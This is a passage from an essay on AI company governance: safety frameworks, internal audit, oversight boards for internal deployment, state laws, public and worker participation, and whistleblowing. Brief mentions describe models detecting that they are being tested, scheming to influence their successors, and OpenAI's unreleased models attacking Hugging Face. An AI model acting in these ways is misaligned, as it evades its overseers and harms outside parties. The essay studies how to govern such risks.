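These are good arguments against treating the announcement as a real slowdown of AI, but weaker ones against the delay itself, because Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks of security work can make a model harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as early as before. Outsiders can more easily judge whether Anthropic used the time well if it publishes the standard it set for the new model and evidence that the model meets it. Lifland also thinks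 the 14-day wait is useful practice for longer ones.

### Twelve frameworks compared

Anthropic's policy is more detailed than most. In December 2025, two months before the rewrite, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, some weighted more heavily than others. The team, from SaferAI, based the criteria on risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, the team gave its reasons, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

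Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

Companies had the most to gain in governance, which covers who decides and who checks. A company that combined the best practices would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of a new model. That makes the low scores harder to excuse, since appointing a risk officer, for example, doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

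Eight of the 12 companies nevertheless scored zero on whether they had an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and Abu Dhabi-based G42 each got 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, and phrases such as "may consider" left them free to decide later whether to pause.

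The study scored companies' written policies and did not assess their conduct. Microsoft scored 25%, even though its Office of Responsible AI handles hundreds of sensitive cases a year, because the score reflects only what Microsoft wrote in its framework for catastrophic risks. A company can follow a vague policy carefully or ignore a precise one. Outsiders can learn something about OpenAI from its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, that they could not learn from reading its framework.

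Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and that scoring involves judgment. They also took their criteria from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, a member of their team, so a developer that preferred another approach to risk would lose marks. But their criticism of vagueness doesn't depend on those criteria, because nobody can check whether a company kept a promise if readers can't tell what it promised.

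They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. A public record of changes helps outsiders see the circumstances and stated reasons behind a looser rule, and Anthropic has kept one. In 2024 it recorded that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and was extending the interval to six months. The company said the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which is plausible.

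The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives a wider view of what companies do. According to Stelling and colleagues, it has 33 indicators in six areas and includes practices beyond the frameworks, but covers the frameworks in less detail. The institute also campaigns, and Techkoll reported that it criticized Anthropic in November for racing to build AI that can improve itself. This campaigning is a reason to read the evidence behind the institute's grades, though it doesn't make them wrong.

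### An internal auditor

The zeros for internal audit suggest a fairly simple remedy. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a permanent team that checks whether a developer's risk management works. The auditors would be company employees but independent of senior management, and they would report directly to the board.

Many listed companies divide this work into three "lines." The people who make the product form the first line and are responsible for managing its risks. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance form the second line, which helps and challenges the first. Auditors form the third. They don't build the product or run the safeguards, so they can check both without judging their own work.

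At Anthropic, the researchers who build a model are in the first line, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is probably in the second. The policy provides for regular internal reviews, and about once a year an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. But the policy doesn't create a permanent team that answers to the directors, and the outside party doesn't assess whether Anthropic's decisions were good.

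Such a team could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they doubted what Sam Altman had told them about safety approvals for GPT-4. An auditor could have asked for the approvals, compared them with the product's launch dates, and reported any discrepancies to the whole board. Schuett adds that auditors could receive concerns from whistleblowers.

Research in other industries associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be partly because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors. Schuett warns that auditors slow work down, that senior managers can win them over, and that their usefulness depends on whether they can recognize bad practices. An auditor trained in accounting could confirm that a safety test took place on the right day, but might not notice that the model had detected that it was being tested.

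### A board for models used inside the company

Most frameworks developed around the decision to release a model, but companies use their most advanced models internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that hardly anyone governs this *internal deployment*, in which only the developer has access to a system. Companies have strong reasons to keep their best models private for a while, because a model that speeds up AI research helps its owner extend its lead over competitors.

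Stix's team at Apollo Research worries mainly about two dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could influence the research that produces its successors, or a company could gain enormous power from its models before governments and the public notice.

Stix and colleagues propose an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team to supervise decisions about internal use. The two bodies would also use technical monitoring and human review to enforce the company's rules on who may use a model and under what conditions. The company would test a model for scheming before using it internally, and share information about the model with selected employees and government agencies. The proposal borrows from the regulation of dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, where some controls apply long before anything goes on sale.

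The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models in the summer of 2026 made the case for such a board much stronger. A team required to pass on the early warnings, and a board with the authority to suspend the tests, would have had a real chance of preventing it.

Anthropic already has parts of this arrangement. Its August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment, and the 14-day wait applies to internal use. But the policy has no separate body for these decisions, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on internal models too.

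The main practical problem is that employees use internal models constantly. A board that had to approve every experiment would either stop the research or approve everything without reviewing it. It would do better to decide a few large questions, such as whether a new model may work on its successor or run for days without supervision, and leave daily monitoring to the team.

### What the law requires

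California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

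New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), according to *New York RAISE Act*, a 2026 article in The Paypers. Illinois has passed a similar law and will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

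These laws can require a company to describe its decision procedure, but none of them appears to specify who inside the company must make the decision. A developer could probably comply by publishing a framework under which the chief executive alone approves every model, and then following it.

Fines for breaking a framework also make firm promises riskier for the company that writes them, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may consider pausing" to "will pause." Independent audits could partly make up for this if auditors check whether the right people made each decision and whether they had the test results at the time.

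Amodei's proposals for a federal law would go further by letting the government block a model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland expects bitter disputes over what counts as unacceptable and sees many other problems with the idea, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

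## Giving the public, users and workers a say

Safety frameworks leave the final decision to a company's executives and directors. The people who use AI models, build them or lose work to them normally have no part in it. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have tried asking the public how AI should behave. Some scholars want to give a company's workers a veto.

A company *consults* people when it asks for their opinions and then decides for itself. People have *representation* when someone they chose, and can replace, takes part in the discussion for them. They have a *vote* when their choice, or their representative's, counts toward the result. Polling a "representative" sample is consultation, though the word makes it easy to mistake for representation. Pollsters use it to mean that the sample has the same mix of ages and incomes as the country. Nobody in the country chose the people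 in the sample, and those people can't later ask the company what it did with their answers.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called the constitution, and learns from the comparisons. Anthropic's staff had compiled the list, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, tried training a model on principles from the public instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

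A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race, which its tools didn't cover. The team left out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was practical, but it excluded people whom AI may affect even if they've never read about it or discussed it.

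Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The team supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, which left 275 statements. It also removed requests that a constitution couldn't satisfy, such as having the AI report illegal activity, so participants could influence how a chatbot talked but not what else Anthropic built.

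The team wanted principles that people with different outlooks could accept. Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, one almost twice as large as the other. For each statement, the team estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Suppose 95% of the larger group agrees with a statement but only 60% of the smaller group does. About 83% of all participants agree, enough to win an ordinary vote, but the statement scores only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed just over 85% support in each.

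The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the experiment as a step toward more democratic AI but describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly addresses this concern because it stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But it protects only minorities that are big and distinctive enough to form a group. If 50 people scattered across both groups strongly objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would still score about 0.90.

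About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
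| Helpfulness, from people's side-by-side comparisons | 6 | 8 (difference not significant) |
| Social bias in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every ideological group | Higher |

The lower bias is encouraging, especially since the drop was comparatively large for disability, which the public's principles specifically mentioned. On political opinions, the model trained on those principles sounded slightly less like the public. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take sides, in line with the principles on impartiality. People may well want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics. The same model was more forthcoming on factual questions. When the team asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other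 model refused to answer.

Raters also compared the two models for harm, and the difference was barely significant. It is unclear which model did better, because the paper labels the score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table. The team had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution, and it left the models to resolve conflicts between principles.

In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants therefore changed a product that millions of people could use, but Anthropic alone chose which of their ideas to adopt.

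### OpenAI's survey and Meta's forum

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In 2025 the company compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). The participants, who could all read English, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without reading the Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

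People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Their agreement with the Spec itself may be lower, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes and tested which of them brought the Spec closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect hints of suicide, but the automated method missed this preference. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, also considering safety policy and products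 already in development. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the exercise, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it didn't:

- **Adopted:** clearer wording on political content for a broad audience. Models may write it regardless of the politician, party or campaign, provided that it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.
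- **Not adopted:** political content tailored to particular people or groups. Many participants wanted this, but OpenAI thought the risk of individualized targeting on a large scale was too great.
- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults. Many participants supported it and OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but said it needed more research and product work.

The adopted change mostly clarified an existing rule, while the other two would have let models do something new. OpenAI was probably right about tailored political content. Someone looking at one persuasive message has little reason to think about how ten million of them would affect an election. But a company is only consulting people if it can overrule them whenever it decides it has a good reason.

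In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, a dataset of around 15,000 criteria for good chatbot answers, many of them written by the participants. The criteria show what people disagreed about. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion was that the chatbot should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another was that it should include the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt, and for this one it leaves out the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views, but they also published the long version, so anyone can see what they dropped.

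They then tested the criteria on 982 people, some new to the project. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria are useful for measuring how far a model is from what a group of people wants. They do not commit OpenAI to anything, and the company noted alongside the examples that these reflected the participants' views and not its own.

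Meta has given people more opportunity to think than OpenAI did with its survey. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online forum on chatbots. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. Most thought it acceptable for a chatbot to remember past conversations or behave like a human, as long as users knew about it. In a forum like this, people can weigh trade-offs. OpenAI admitted that its survey didn't address them, because participants judged each answer in isolation. Neither company was bound by the results.

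These disagreements persist in larger samples. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and found that respondents' preferences varied substantially more than AI models' responses did. Any single set of default rules will therefore disappoint many people, however carefully a company collects their views.

### Erotica, mathematics and philanthropy

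OpenAI has also consulted smaller groups of experts and community leaders. In October 2025, it announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose members it chose. They include specialists in psychology, child development and human-computer interaction, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Some of them had advised on parental controls before the council formally launched, and their feedback shaped the tone of the messages that ChatGPT sends parents when a teenager seems to be in distress. The council advises, but "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make," the company wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*.

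The hardest case so far for OpenAI's wellbeing council was the erotica that many survey participants had wanted and Sam Altman had promised. The council unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed it on the plan in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members thought users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age limit. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach," thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

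OpenAI kept working on the feature. At one point its age check was misclassifying minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. In March the company shelved the plan indefinitely.

The council may have helped to stop the feature, but it wasn't the only influence. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) credits all three groups. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* emphasizes employees and investors, and adds that OpenAI had trouble training the models. OpenAI needs its investors and employees much more than it needs a council it appointed, so their objections probably had more influence.

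The public and the experts gave OpenAI opposite advice. The experts' advice was better informed, because they considered children's safety and emotional dependence, which the survey left out. Engadget described a council of eight, but OpenAI's announcement now lists six, with no explanation for the difference.

Several mathematicians insisted on more independence when OpenAI approached them about an external advisory board. The company wanted advice on how to release results from an internal model, which had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead set up their own Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, takes no payment from AI companies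 and publishes its recommendations. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) explained that members had accepted no limits on what they could say publicly beyond ordinary confidentiality. He wrote that the group wanted to represent mathematicians' interests, but "we may end up doing a terrible job at it."

Mathematicians hadn't elected AGMAI, so the group asked for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Because companies were doing this anyway, the group also recommended ways to publish the results responsibly.

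A week later OpenAI released a broad range of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice, set up procedures for corrections and citations, and was still looking for a community-run home for the papers that would meet the guidelines. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise and of using the group to make itself look legitimate. OpenAI had accepted advice on how to release the work but not on whether to do it at all. Axon treated its ethics board in much the same way, following the advice that required it to give up the least. The mathematicians' independence still helped, because they had published their whole answer and everyone could see which part OpenAI left out.

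In April 2025, OpenAI appointed a commission with the narrower job of advising on its nonprofit's charitable work. California and Delaware were reviewing the company's plans to restructure at the time. The members included the labor leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of a health foundation who later joined the well-being council. They met community groups, mainly in California, and reported in July. OpenAI then announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organizations. The process was quick, and useful to the organizations that received grants. But the negotiations over who would control the company were separate, between OpenAI and the two states' attorneys general.

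### Ferreras's case for a second chamber

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras thinks that AI companies' own workers should have real power over decisions. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, builds the case in steps:

1. AI development is open-ended. A car has a clear purpose and a short list of possible safety features, but AI developers keep remaking their decisions about what a system is for and how to build it.
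2. Regulators can't keep up with this from outside. They know less than the companies and find out later, so they either stifle useful work or end up with rules that suit the companies.
3. Workers know about problems sooner than regulators do, understand the technology better than directors do, and have a variety of ethical concerns.
4. Giving workers a hearing, or protecting those who speak out, isn't enough. Companies can offer departing staff generous payments in return for silence, and directors who answer only to investors can ignore what they hear.
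5. Workers therefore need power of their own.

Ferreras proposes adding a second chamber, elected by the workers, alongside the board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and the workers' chamber could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Ferreras compares today's companies to a Britain ruled by the House of Lords, with no House of Commons.

The third step fits much of what has happened at OpenAI. Testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update before users did, and staff noticed suspicious activity weeks before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The second step is too strong. Regulators also know less than the drug companies and banks they oversee, and they deal with this partly by forcing those companies to hand over information. California has begun to do the same with AI developers.

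The first step is also in tension with the conclusion. If the important choices in AI are small and made constantly, a veto over the main strategic decisions will miss most of them. OpenAI thought the GPT-4o update was minor, so nobody would have sent it to a second chamber. Ferreras wants workers' judgment to count in every decision the company makes, but this would require representation closer to daily work, such as elected safety representatives on each team.

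The biggest problem with giving workers a say is that those who see a danger first may not want to stop it, because they may also have the most to lose from a delay. Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return in 2023, so a workers' chamber would very likely have vetoed his dismissal. That might have been the right result, but it would have protected a chief executive from directors who doubted what he told them about safety.

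The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, offers a looser set of options. It suggests committees of workers and special voting stock for employees. The model for the stock is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees' shares ten times the votes of ordinary ones when it went public in 2021. *Shared Code* also proposes a council of experts and members of the public, which could hold a board seat, and juries of specialists to judge when a test result has crossed a threshold.

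To protect a company's purpose, they suggest a *golden share*, which would let an outside organization block certain violations of the mission, or a *perpetual purpose trust*, which would own the company, as one does at the clothing maker Patagonia. They acknowledge that such a trust usually needs a business with positive cash flow and that investors are wary of it.

These proposals partly correct the weaknesses in Ferreras's proposal. A council that includes the public could speak for people whom neither investors nor workers represent, such as illustrators who lose work to image generators. But the other directors can easily outvote a single board member. The voting stock that Anthropic has since given its employees apparently lets them help overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That gives workers power over a body meant to restrain the company, rather than power to restrain the company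 themselves.

### What worker-elected directors have changed

Germany has the longest experience with workers on boards. In its largest companies, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers, but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who breaks ties. In most medium-sized companies, workers elect a third of the board.

The best study of worker directors is *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining. It compares German companies founded shortly before and shortly after a change in the law in August 1994. That month, Germany stopped requiring new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees to give workers a third of the board seats, but kept the rule for existing ones. Companies with worker directors had more capital, such as machinery and buildings, and outsourced less. The worker directors didn't raise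 wages and had no clear effect on profits. This counts against the common fear that investors will stop investing if workers get power.

In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies above and below that size, before and after the law. They found no effect on how many people quit, and at most small improvements in job quality. Their interviews and surveys suggested that representation mostly helped people share information and gave workers little extra power.

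An older German study by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) was less favorable. It found that companies where workers held half the board seats traded at a 31% discount compared with those where workers held a third. But the companies with equal representation were generally larger, so the comparison is weaker than one based on founding dates. Shareholders might also pay less for a company that treats its workers better, which wouldn't mean the company was worse for everyone else.

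So a minority of worker directors seems fairly safe for a business, and AI companies that spend enormous sums on computers needn't assume that it would deter investment. But these studies measured wages, investment and share prices, not harm to the public. Volkswagen's workers held half the seats on its supervisory board while the company was cheating on emissions tests. The studies also provide little evidence about Ferreras's proposal, because a chamber with a full veto would give workers much more power than a third of the seats, or even half of them with a tie-breaking vote for the shareholders.

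Another difference is that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic own stock that a cautious decision could make less valuable, whereas a German car worker depends mainly on a salary. *Shared Code* accepts that employees can't necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest, particularly when a relatively small elite stands to make a lot of money.

Ferreras could fairly reply that investors hold shares too, and that workers at least have other motives as well. But the workers' chamber is supposed to counterbalance the shareholders' chamber, and workers who own stock would share some of the shareholders' motives. One remedy would be to give each worker one vote regardless of how much stock they own, and to include support staff and the contractors who rate models' answers, few of whom are likely to own much. Another would be to let workers delay a release but not force one through. Employees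 worried about a release could then slow it, while those who wanted to get rich faster would have little use for their votes.

### A right to warn

Employees without a vote can still raise concerns outside the company. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Ferreras quotes. They wrote that until governments oversee AI companies effectively, employees "are among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public."

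They asked companies to make four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

The signers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet illegal.

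California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. Since January 2026 it has protected certain employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and brief officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses. OpenAI's directors had no such reporting system in 2023.

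But the law is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect contractors, or engineers who come across a problem in other work. It doesn't protect people who go to journalists, although journalists discovered what the Israeli military was storing on Microsoft's servers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, so, like OpenAI's own framework, it would probably not cover a flattering chatbot.
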